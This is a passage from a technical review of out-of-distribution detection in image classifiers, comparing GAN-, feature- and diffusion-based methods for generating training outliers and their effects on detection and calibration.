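A better generator, they argue, produces the complement of the data, samples that fill the gaps between classes. If the classifier has to call everything in a gap fake, the boundaries between classes end up in the gaps and do not cut through groups of similar images. Their generator minimises

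$$-H(p_G) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x) > \epsilon]\big] + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{p_G} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}} f(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

The entropy $H(p_G)$ rewards varied samples. The middle term penalises samples whose density $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. A pretrained PixelCNN++ estimates this density, and $\epsilon$ is set at the 10th percentile of the densities of real images. The squared term keeps the average features of generated images close to those of real ones, so that the samples do not drift too far from the data.

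The density term helped only slightly. On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, it reduced average test errors from 85.0 to 79.5 out of 10,000, but results varied by about 10 errors between runs. On SVHN, the error rate went from 4.25% to 4.19%. The SVHN generator already produced unrealistic images, and even the most probable of them fell below the likelihood threshold, so the density term had nothing to penalise. Dai and colleagues expected the same for CIFAR-10 and did not train a density model for it, partly because they lacked the computing power. Their overall method still did well, and the variety term contributed more on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

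The likelihood paradox suggests a further problem with using PixelCNN++ to find outliers. A generator that avoids images with high likelihoods would also avoid smooth, simple images such as house numbers, so the classifier's training samples would not include them.

Lee and colleagues' method uses the classifier in place of a density model. They consider this simpler and less computationally demanding, and it avoids the likelihood paradox. But the generator then depends on the classifier's estimate of where the data are sparse, which may be badly wrong early in training.

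### Results on photographs and house numbers

Lee and colleagues tested the full method with a 13-layer version of VGGNet, a convolutional network, and scored images by maximum softmax probability. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. For comparison, they also trained classifiers with the confidence loss on real outliers, using SVHN images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and vice versa.

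| ID data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers | GAN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used in training) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used in training) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

GAN outliers improved detection in every row. They did not harm classification: accuracy went from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on SVHN. For the SVHN classifier the gain is large, from about half of the LSUN scenes to nearly all of them. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of LSUN scenes caught almost triples, but it still misses six in ten. (Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on images from the test outlier sets, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.)

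Training with real house numbers from SVHN as outliers taught the CIFAR-10 classifier to detect only house numbers. On LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, it did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Using CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for the SVHN classifier worked almost perfectly, and beat using GAN samples in every row of the results. This is probably because CIFAR-10 is more varied. It shows animals and vehicles against many backgrounds, so a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on them also does so on other photographs. House numbers cover a much narrower range. Their failure as training outliers is therefore weak evidence against real outliers in general, and the OpenImages results show that a varied collection can work well for CIFAR-10.

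Samples from an ordinary GAN, trained beforehand to imitate the data, often improved detection too, though less than samples from the new GAN. Some of the method's benefit therefore comes from using a GAN at all, even without the term that steers samples towards the edge. A GAN that imitated the data perfectly would have given no benefit, but Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary GANs are imperfect enough to produce a few samples in sparse regions, which fits the density-ratio formula.

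Lee and colleagues also tried to make the generated outliers more varied by penalising similarity between generated images in the same batch. With this penalty, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected more LSUN scenes (49.1% instead of 39.1%) and more Tiny ImageNet images (44.8% instead of 35.0%), but only about half as many house numbers (13.2% instead of 25.4%). They left the penalty as an option because it complicates training and its benefit is uncertain.

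The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was an unusually weak baseline. Its AUROC was 40.7% against LSUN and 46.6% against SVHN, so it tended to be more confident about outliers than about its own test images. Training with GAN outliers raised these figures to 75.1% and 66.8%. But Ren and colleagues obtained 91.0% against SVHN using the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ordinary classifier, which had 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, detected 52% of SVHN images at the same threshold, twice as many as the GAN-trained VGGNet. The networks differ in design and training, so this is not a fair test of the GAN, but it suggests that switching to a better classifier can improve detection more than training a weak one with generated outliers.

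## Do generated outliers surround the data, and do newer generators do better?

The GAN method needs samples all around the training data, because the classifier learns nothing about parts of the boundary that have no samples nearby. Lee and colleagues' generator produced samples around the whole boundary of their two-dimensional data, but only with a classifier already trained on nearby outliers. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this is unrealistic, because anyone who had such outliers wouldn't need a generator.

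Vernekar and colleagues therefore trained the GAN and the classifier together from scratch, on two round clusters of points in two dimensions. Even after much tuning, the samples followed only part of the boundary and varied too little to improve detection. The same happened in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere. They show this in plots and don't measure coverage, but they reasonably expect a GAN that fails in two or three dimensions to do worse in thousands.

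### What the generator's loss rewards

The generator's loss is an average over its own samples, so it doesn't directly penalize the generator for leaving a stretch of the boundary without samples. The discriminator does discourage crowding, because it learns to reject samples wherever fakes are much more common than real data. But this pushes the generator towards copying the training data, which are sparse at the boundary, so it pushes samples only weakly towards any particular part of the boundary.

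Suppose 98% of the training data lie in the middle of a region, 1% at its left edge and 1% at its right edge. One generator splits its samples equally between the two edges, and another produces only left-edge samples. Against the best possible discriminator, the GAN term $V$ is −0.098 for the first and −0.056 for the second. The generator is trained to minimize $V$, but covering both edges instead of one lowers it by only 0.042.

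The classifier's penalty can easily outweigh that. With $\beta = 1$, the one-sided generator has the lower total loss when the KL penalty is more than 0.085 higher at the right edge than at the left. In a two-class problem, this happens if the classifier is undecided at the left edge and 70% confident at the right.

Training then tends to preserve the imbalance. The classifier receives outliers only at the left edge, so it stays uncertain there and confident at the right edge, where outliers would help most. As a result, nothing pushes the generator to produce samples elsewhere.

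### When outliers do surround the data

Vernekar and colleagues also tested whether outliers completely surrounding both clusters would be enough. They used these outliers to train a classifier with the confidence loss, then tested it on a square from −50 to 50 in each direction. The classifier was highly confident about many points far from the data. A second classifier, with an extra "reject" class for outliers, correctly assigned the distant points to that class. Both classifiers worked when the training outliers came from the whole square.

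They explain this by the growth in confidence far from the data that Meinke and Hein warned of. Far enough out in a given direction, the outputs of a network of piecewise-linear units are linear in distance. At distance $\alpha$, the logit of class $k$ is $s_k \alpha + a_k$, so the class with the largest slope $s_k$ eventually gets nearly all the probability. If two slopes differ by 0.1 and the constants are equal, the odds between the classes are 2.7 to 1 at distance 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at distance 100. The confidence loss makes the logits equal on the ring, but nothing makes their slopes equal beyond it.

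With a reject class, the same growth can help. If the reject logit has the steepest slope in every direction, the network's confidence that an input is an outlier rises the further out the input lies. Vernekar and colleagues found this in their experiments but can't guarantee that training will produce it.

This may explain why researchers disagree about the reject class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it matched the confidence loss when the outliers were varied photographs, which resemble outliers from the whole square. Lee and colleagues found that it did much worse with house numbers, which don't surround photographs of animals and vehicles.

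### Directions that lead away from all images

Image data is also hard to surround because, according to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If that surface were a sheet of paper hanging in a room, surrounding it would take outliers in front of it and behind it, as well as beyond its edges. A GAN that learns to produce realistic images will mostly generate points close to the sheet.

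In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) generate both kinds of outlier with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder $h$ compresses an image $x$ to a short code $z$ (eight numbers for MNIST), and its decoder $g$ rebuilds an image from the code and the class.

For outliers off the surface, they compute the Jacobian $J = \partial g / \partial z$ at $z = h(x)$. This matrix has 784 rows, one per pixel, and eight columns, each of which shows how the image changes when one number in the code changes. The columns span the directions that stay on the surface. Any direction $v$ with $J^{\top} v = 0$ is perpendicular to all of them, so the program draws a random unit vector of this kind and moves the training image along it:

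$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v, \qquad \beta \text{ between } 0.1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Here $\beta$ is a step length, not the weight in the confidence loss. Even the longest step changes a pixel by only about 9 brightness levels out of 255 on average, and most of the change is in the background.

To make outliers on the surface, they fit a Gaussian to the codes of each class and find the Mahalanobis distance that encloses 95% of the training data. They draw codes evenly from the ellipsoid at that distance and decode them into images. They then train a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of outliers.

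Full coverage is hard because an MNIST image has 784 − 8 = 776 perpendicular directions, and covering them all would take many outliers for every training image. Vernekar and colleagues report that a few were enough in practice. When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, their method reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 67.0% for Lee and colleagues' GAN. When trained on MNIST and tested against handwritten letters, it reached 99.6%, compared with 93.0% for the GAN.

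The method helped less with new classes of the same kind of image. For a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9, the method reached 93.8%, the GAN 92.9% and the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier 94.2%. The experiments, all on greyscale images, changed the outliers and the loss together, so better coverage may account for only part of the gains.

### Three repairs to the GAN

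Sricharan and Srivastava kept the GAN but reversed the generator's objectives. Their ConfGAN generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator identifies as fake and the classifier labels with confidence. Confidently classified static, which Lee and colleagues' generator is trained to avoid, meets both objectives. The generator's version of the penalty swaps $P_\theta$ and $\mathcal{U}$, so the generator can't increase it without limit.

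This loss doesn't require coverage either, but it should keep the generator moving to new regions. Once the classifier has learned to assign low confidence to one group of samples, producing them no longer lowers the generator's loss, so the generator has to move to another region where the classifier is overconfident. For a classifier of handwritten characters, ConfGAN produced well-defined fragments of characters, while Lee and colleagues' GAN produced complete ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, ConfGAN's AUROC was about 12 percentage points higher on average over three outlier sets.

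Boundary-aware learning, by Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, moves the GAN from pixels to the features of an already trained classifier, which stays unchanged. The generator learns to imitate the features of ID images. The discriminator, which also sees a class label, learns to reject several kinds of negative example:

- features drawn uniformly from the box that just contains the current batch of real features;
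- real features paired with a wrong label;
- generated features that the program has pushed in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score.

The pushed features are meant to lie at the boundary, so the discriminator determines where the boundary is. As the generator improves, these features start closer to the real data and become harder to reject. The final score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by the discriminator's output.

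Pei and colleagues tested the parts of the loss with CIFAR-10 as the training data and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, which applies to all figures for missed outliers below, an ordinary classifier missed 41.1% of outliers. The ordinary GAN loss alone reduced this to 17.9%, and adding the wrong labels and other negative examples reduced it to 5.0%. AUROC changed much less, from 96.6% to 97.0%, so the additions mainly helped at the strict threshold.

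TailGAN is the only one of the three whose loss explicitly penalises samples that crowd together. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, first train a GAN that also provides a density $p_g$. They then train a second generator $T$ to minimise the average over its samples of

$$p_g(T(z_i)) + w_d \min_j \lVert T(z_i) - x_j \rVert + w_e\, p_g(T(z_i)) \log p_g(T(z_i)) + w_s\, \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{\lVert T(z_i) - T(z_j) \rVert^2}.$$

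The first term pushes samples towards low density and the second keeps them near some training image $x_j$, so together they define the boundary. The entropy term, weighted by $w_e$, encourages the samples to spread out. The last term compares distances between random inputs with distances between the resulting samples. If two inputs lie 1 apart and their samples only 0.1 apart, the ratio is 100, so the loss is large when the generator maps many inputs to nearly the same image.

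Samples can be widely spaced and still leave large gaps around the data. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Dionelis and colleagues report an average distance of 218 from a generated sample to the nearest CIFAR-10 image, compared with 516 for CIFAR-100 and 771 for SVHN. This shows that the samples are near the CIFAR-10 images, but samples gathered at one part of the edge would give similar distances. A test of coverage would measure the distance from each training image at the edge to the nearest generated sample. TailGAN also relies on a density model of images, so the likelihood paradox may affect it, as it may affect Dai and colleagues' generator.

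### Sampling outliers from features

Later methods dropped the GAN. A classifier's features have far fewer dimensions than its input images, and random sampling reaches every direction without training a generator to do so.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, developed virtual outlier synthesis mainly for object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. It repeats four steps during training:

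1. The program stores recent feature vectors of each class and computes their means $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as the Mahalanobis detector does.
2. It draws 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian.
3. It keeps the least likely vector of each class as an outlier.
4. It trains the network to separate these outliers from real features by their energy.

The energy of an input with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ is $E = -\log \sum_k \exp(f_k)$. It is low when at least one logit is large. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, while three logits of 1 give −2.1. A small extra network turns the energy into a probability that the input is ID, which is used as the detection score.

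In VOS, the boundary is therefore the region where about one in 10,000 draws from a Gaussian lands. In 512 dimensions, a typical draw from a standard Gaussian lies 22.6 from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 25.3 away, only 12% further. As long as the features are Gaussian, the outliers stay close to the data without a loss term to keep them there.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, avoid that assumption. If the features of a class form a crescent, their mean lies in the empty hollow, which a Gaussian would treat as the most typical place of all. Their method, NPOS, measures sparsity directly, by the distance from each feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

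1. The program scales the training features to length one and computes this distance for each.
2. It selects the few hundred vectors of each class with the largest distances as boundary points.
3. Around each boundary point, it draws about 1,000 candidates from a small Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. It keeps the candidates furthest from their neighbours in the training data, and a small network learns to separate them from real features.

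The boundary is now wherever the training features are sparse, so it can follow both sides of a crescent of data. The last step is meant to remove candidates that land among the data, but it only ranks them. *OVOR* (2024), which uses the same sampler in a method for teaching a classifier new classes in stages, notes that some of the outliers the sampler returns can still lie within the training samples.

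To isolate the effect of the sampling, Tao and colleagues combined their classification loss with VOS's Gaussian sampling. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this hybrid missed 15.1% of outliers on average, while NPOS missed 5.8% (7.4% over five runs). On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the hybrid missed 41.3% and NPOS 37.9%, and both had an AUROC of about 91.2%. The more accurate boundary therefore helped much less on the larger task.

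Feature quality mattered about as much. When Tao and colleagues trained NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the loss that pulls each class into a compact cluster, it missed 17.9% of the outliers on ImageNet-100.

### How close should the outliers be?

All these methods assume that outliers near the boundary teach the classifier more than distant ones. The experiments support this only in part. Du and colleagues compared VOS with other outliers for an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, and tested on pictures from another collection, COCO:

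| Training outliers | AUROC, % |
|---|---|
| Mixtures of two real objects' pixels (better of two settings) | 64.0 |
| Real features plus fixed Gaussian noise | 68.0 |
| Background regions of the same pictures (best of three selections) | 77.3 |
| Images from Lee and colleagues' GAN | 83.7 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |

The outliers closest to real objects or pictures perform worst. Du and colleagues say that the background regions are too close to the ID data, and the same probably applies to the noisy features. Pure noise, which is placed without regard to the boundary, does better than the GAN and comes within 3 percentage points of VOS. Outliers that are too close evidently do harm, but getting the distance exactly right helps only a little here.

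Another experiment in the paper varied how many of the 10,000 draws to keep. With speckle-noised PASCAL VOC pictures as the test outliers, AUROC fell from 83.4% with only the least likely draw to 74.3% with the ten least likely. Keeping ten also means training on ten times as many outliers, so the drop isn't clear evidence that outliers should be as improbable as possible. Their number may matter more than their distance, because in 512 dimensions the tenth least likely draw is only about 2% closer to the centre than the least likely one.

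Pei and colleagues compared sampling uniformly from a box with sampling from the low-density regions of class Gaussians. Uniform samples don't follow the boundary, and in many dimensions almost all of them land in empty space. Uniform sampling still did better with two features (96.5% AUROC against 94.3%), equally well with 512 and slightly better with 1,024 (98.8% against 98.5%). In both versions, however, the discriminator also trained on the features pushed towards the boundary, so the comparison doesn't show that distant outliers are enough on their own.

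Tao and colleagues varied several NPOS settings on ImageNet-100, and the clearest result was that adding generated outliers to the training helps. Training lasted 20 passes through the data. Introducing the outliers at pass 10 gave 5.8% missed outliers, while introducing them at pass 20, which effectively means never, gave 32.7%.

The evidence on the position of the generated outliers is weaker. Selecting more boundary points per class brings in points from less sparse regions, but the share of outliers missed showed no steady trend as the selection grew from 100 to 400, ranging from 6.1% to 10.6%. None of these runs started from randomly chosen training points, which would be the direct test.

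The number of candidates around each boundary point had a larger effect. NPOS missed 19.3% with 600 candidates, 5.8% with 1,000, and 10.6% with 1,400. Distance probably doesn't explain the differences, because the furthest of 1,400 Gaussian draws in 512 dimensions is less than 1% further out than the furthest of 600. The low miss rate at 1,000 may partly reflect luck or tuning.

Detection also got worse when the variance $\sigma^2$ was very large. Tao and colleagues attribute this to outliers overlapping with the data. It seems more likely that the outliers landed too far from the data, since in a space of 512 dimensions, noise with a variance of 10 moves a point by about 72, compared with 7 for a variance of 0.1. If so, this result would support the view that generated outliers should be close to the data.

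### Turning features into pictures

People can't judge from a feature vector whether it represents a sensible outlier. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Dream-OOD, a method that converts outlier features into images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text.

Stable Diffusion represents a word such as "hen" as a vector, its token embedding. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the embedding of its class name. For an image with scaled features $z$ and class embedding $\Gamma(y)$, the loss is

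$$-\log \frac{\exp(\Gamma(y)^{\top} z / t)}{\sum_j \exp(\Gamma(y_j)^{\top} z / t)},$$

where $t$ is a temperature. Images and class names now share a space, and a vector near "hen" but outside the cluster of hen photographs should produce something like a hen that isn't one.

Dream-OOD finds such vectors with the NPOS procedure, which selects training features with distant neighbours, draws candidates around them and keeps the furthest. It then replaces the class name's embedding in the prompt with each remaining vector, and Stable Diffusion generates the picture. The classifier trains on these pictures with an energy loss like the one in VOS. The method needs no collection of outliers, but Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion captioned images, so the outliers contain much outside information.

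BOOD, by Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keeps the shared space and the diffusion model but defines the boundary differently. It looks for the place where the classifier changes its prediction:

1. Starting from each training feature $z$ with label $y$, the program repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classification loss, $z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \ell(f(z), y))$.
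2. It counts the steps until the predicted class changes and selects the features with the lowest counts.
3. It pushes these features across the boundary and a fixed number of steps further.
4. The diffusion model turns the results into images.

This boundary separates classes, which isn't the same as marking the edge of the data. Suppose one class lies around −1 on a line and another around +1. The data then thin out near −2, 0 and +2. NPOS could choose boundary points in all three places, but BOOD would choose only features near 0, where the prediction changes. BOOD therefore isn't designed to surround the data. Too many extra steps could also carry a feature into the middle of the neighbouring class, where it would no longer be an outlier.

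Yet BOOD detected more outliers than Dream-OOD. The average share of missed outliers fell from 40.3% to 10.7% with CIFAR-100 as the training data, but only from 38.8% to 35.4% with ImageNet-100. The two methods share most of their other steps, so the choice of features probably explains much of the difference, but it's unclear why it matters so much more for CIFAR-100. Other differences in training may also have contributed, because Liao and colleagues apparently didn't retrain Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100. Their figures for it match the earlier paper's exactly.

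### Outliers as features or as pixels

Dream-OOD selects outliers in much the same way as NPOS but trains on pictures instead of features. The table shows the percentage of outliers that each method missed. Du and colleagues report the ImageNet-100 results for NPOS and Dream-OOD, and Liao and colleagues report the rest.

| Training data | Test outliers | NPOS (features) | Dream-OOD (pictures) | BOOD (pictures) |
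|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Plants (iNaturalist) | 53.8 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | Scenes (Places) | 59.7 | 39.9 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | Scenes (SUN) | 53.5 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 9.0 | 54.0 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 11.1 | 58.8 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (Places365) | 79.1 | 70.9 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 56.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
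| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (iSUN) | 51.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 35.2 | 46.6 | 5.1 |

All three did far better than Lee and colleagues' GAN, which missed 85% of outliers on ImageNet-100 and 87% on CIFAR-100 in the same comparisons. NPOS and Dream-OOD have similar averages, but training on features works better for textures and house numbers, while training on generated pictures works better for plants and scenes. A likely reason is that a diffusion model prompted with something close to an object's name tends to produce photographs of objects in surroundings, so few of the training pictures show plain surfaces. BOOD has the same weakness on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-100, so training on generated pictures doesn't always cause it.

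An outlier generated as a feature vector enters near the end of the network, so its part of the loss directly trains only the layers after that point, whereas a generated image passes through the whole network and can change how the early layers process images. But outliers are harder to control when they are generated as pixels. In Du and colleagues' VOS experiments on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' GAN reached an AUROC of 89.6% with one network and 54.1% with another, while VOS reached 94.1% and 95.3%.

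Generating pictures with a diffusion model avoids the instability of GAN training but loses some of the precision with which the features were chosen. The model has to generate a picture from a feature vector unlike any it was trained on, and the features the classifier computes from that picture may not match the vector. An outlier chosen just beyond the boundary may therefore end up far outside it, or back among the training data.

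## Do generated outliers improve a classifier's calibration?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can get better at detecting outliers while its predicted probabilities become less accurate. Calibration refers to the accuracy of those probabilities, but OOD researchers use the word in two ways.

In the strict sense, a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Lee and colleagues call their classifiers "confidence-calibrated" because the classifiers are unsure about outliers. They measured accuracy and outlier detection, but not whether confidence matched accuracy on in-distribution images.

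### Two classifiers that each meet one standard

The usual measure of strict calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Experimenters sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

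Suppose two ten-class classifiers, A and B, give the same labels to 100 ID images but differ in confidence. Both then receive 100 outliers.

| Inputs | Number | Correct | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ID images | 20 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Medium ID images | 30 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Easy ID images | 50 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Outliers | 100 | none | 90% | 10% |

On the ID images, A has a calibration error of zero. But it is 90% confident about every outlier, and its AUROC is 25%. B is 10% confident about every outlier, the lowest confidence a ten-class classifier can have, and its AUROC is 100%. But B is underconfident in every bin on the ID images, so its calibration error there is 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 23%.

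A low calibration error also doesn't show that a classifier can tell easy images from hard ones. Both classifiers label 76 of the 100 images correctly, so either would have a calibration error of zero if it reported 76% confidence for every image.

### How a uniform penalty lowers confidence on valid images

Training with the confidence loss can turn a classifier like A into one like B. By the formula for the classifier's optimum, confidence on a clear image falls from 98% to 54% in regions where generated samples are as common as real ones. The predicted label is still correct 98% of the time, so the classifier is underconfident by 44 percentage points. If a tenth of all ID images lay in such regions, they would add 4.4 percentage points to the calibration error.

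An ideal classifier would not have this problem with distant outliers, which never occur among valid images. But real networks often start out overconfident, so lowering their confidence a little could improve calibration. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) cites a 110-layer network whose average confidence on CIFAR-100 was much higher than its accuracy. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether the penalty improves calibration or worsens it.

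Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that Outlier Exposure with real outliers lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and made its mistakes harder to recognise. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the classifier accepted 38.8% of its mistakes after Outlier Exposure, compared with 30.2% after ordinary training. They attribute this to the penalty squeezing each class into a tight cluster of features, which loses information about how hard each image is.

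They also moved the outliers closer to the data by blending each one with a training image. One version of the training target combined the image's true class with a uniform distribution, in the same proportions as the blend. A second network trained this way accepted 61.8% of its mistakes, compared with 43.3% under ordinary training. Assigning the outlier's share of the target to an extra reject class instead reduced the figure to 39.6%. Both versions used the same blended images, so the uniform target seems to have caused the increase. These figures measure how well confidence ranks right and wrong answers, which is related to calibration error but distinct from it.

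The reject-class version, OpenMix, gives up some outlier detection in return. With the first network, its average AUROC over six outlier sets was 96.9%, compared with 98.6% for Outlier Exposure and 92.3% for ordinary training.

Papadopoulos and colleagues keep the uniform target but add a term to the loss that controls confidence on ID images:

$$\lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{train}} - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[\max_k P_\theta(k \mid x)\big]\Big)^2.$$

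The extra term pulls the average confidence towards the training accuracy $A_{\text{train}}$, measured before the outliers are introduced. Classifiers trained this way had a lower calibration error than ordinary ones on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. The comparison was with ordinary training, so it doesn't show what the outliers did without the extra term. The term controls only the average. A classifier that is 10 points too confident on half its images and 10 points too unsure on the rest has the right average but a calibration error of 10%. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly would have a target close to 100%, whatever its accuracy on new images.

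### Generating outliers for each class

The most direct evidence on generated outliers comes from Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*. Their GAN doesn't try to surround the whole data set. It surrounds each class separately with out-of-class samples, which may be ordinary members of another class. Training has three parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and to rebuild them from a code and a class label. Its weights are then fixed.
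2. A conditional GAN learns to generate codes for a given class, which the autoencoder turns into images.
3. The classifier, which trains alternately with the GAN, learns to separate each class from the other classes and from the images generated for it.

The generator's loss is lower for codes that resemble real ones but whose images the classifier places outside the class. Another term encourages coverage by rewarding codes that lie in different directions around the real ones. In two dimensions, the generated samples surrounded each class without any pretraining on outliers.

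The classifier is one-versus-all, meaning that it has a separate output $C_y$ for each class $y$, the probability that the input belongs to that class and not to the rest. With $n$ equally common classes, a real image $x$ of class $y$ and a generated image $\tilde{x}$ for the same class contribute

$$-\log C_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{y' \ne y}\log\big(1 - C_{y'}(x)\big) - (1-\lambda)\log\big(1 - C_y(\tilde{x})\big)$$

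to its loss. The weight $\lambda$ balances real against generated out-of-class images, and values of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best.

After training, the outputs are converted into class probabilities $p_y$ and a separate probability that the input is ID:

$$\tilde{C}_y = \frac{C_y}{C_y + (n-1)(1 - C_y)}, \qquad p_y = \frac{\tilde{C}_y}{\sum_{y'} \tilde{C}_{y'}}, \qquad P(\text{ID}) = \sum_y p_y\,\tilde{C}_y.$$

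With five classes, an output of 0.20 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others gives $\tilde{C}_y$ values of 0.059 and 0.0025. The class probability of "cat" is then 85%, but the probability that the image is ID is only 5%. The classifier can therefore reject an image without spreading its class probabilities evenly, which Lee and colleagues' penalty doesn't allow.

This separation doesn't guarantee calibrated class probabilities. Oberdiek and colleagues prove that the probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but their proof assumes training without generated images. They acknowledge that their method breaks this assumption and rely on experiments instead.

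In those experiments, half the classes of each data set were ID, and the outliers were the other half plus images from sets such as SVHN and MNIST. The table gives percentages, where "mistakes" is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones and "outliers" is the AUROC for OOD detection. In the rows with dropout, random parts of the network were still switched off during testing, and the predictions are averages over repeated passes.

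| ID data | Method | Accuracy | Mistakes | Outliers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-versus-all, no generated images | 82.8 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | UQGAN | 87.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier with dropout | 85.1 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | UQGAN with dropout | 90.3 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-versus-all, no generated images | 50.9 | 76.2 | 63.0 | 23.9 |
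| CIFAR-100 | UQGAN | 56.6 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary classifier with dropout | 59.9 | 82.6 | 67.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | UQGAN with dropout | 64.5 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 10.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One-versus-all, no generated images | 35.2 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | UQGAN | 34.3 | 71.9 | 79.3 | 48.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary classifier with dropout | 43.5 | 80.6 | 63.4 | 2.8 |
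| Tiny ImageNet | UQGAN with dropout | 45.6 | 79.2 | 95.0 | 5.9 |

UQGAN improved outlier detection on all three data sets, and improved accuracy in every comparison except Tiny ImageNet without dropout. Its detection of misclassified examples improved on CIFAR-10 but got worse on the other two.

With the generated images, calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose by less than the variation between runs. Without dropout, it rose by 10 points on one of the other two sets and by 37 points on the other. Oberdiek and colleagues conclude that the images do not significantly affect calibration error, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but doesn't fit the other two sets.

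UQGAN is much better calibrated with dropout, but the experiments didn't include a one-versus-all classifier with dropout and no generated images, so it is unclear whether the outliers helped lower the calibration error. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers, trained without outliers, had calibration errors of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and 16.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

Underconfidence can't explain the worst result, UQGAN's calibration error of 48.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy there was 34.3%, and a classifier that is underconfident in every bin can't have a calibration error higher than its accuracy. UQGAN must therefore have been overconfident on many images. One possible reason is that converting its outputs to class probabilities can turn a set of low outputs into a confident choice, as in the "cat" example.

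Oberdiek and colleagues also retrained Lee and colleagues' method on the same networks and strictly measured its calibration, which the original paper had not done. Calibration error was lower than with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (9.3% versus 11.3%), but higher on CIFAR-100 (27.2% versus 19.1%) and Tiny ImageNet (35.5% versus 26.0%). The errors on the two larger sets varied by several percentage points between runs, so the increases are weak evidence at best that the method worsens calibration.

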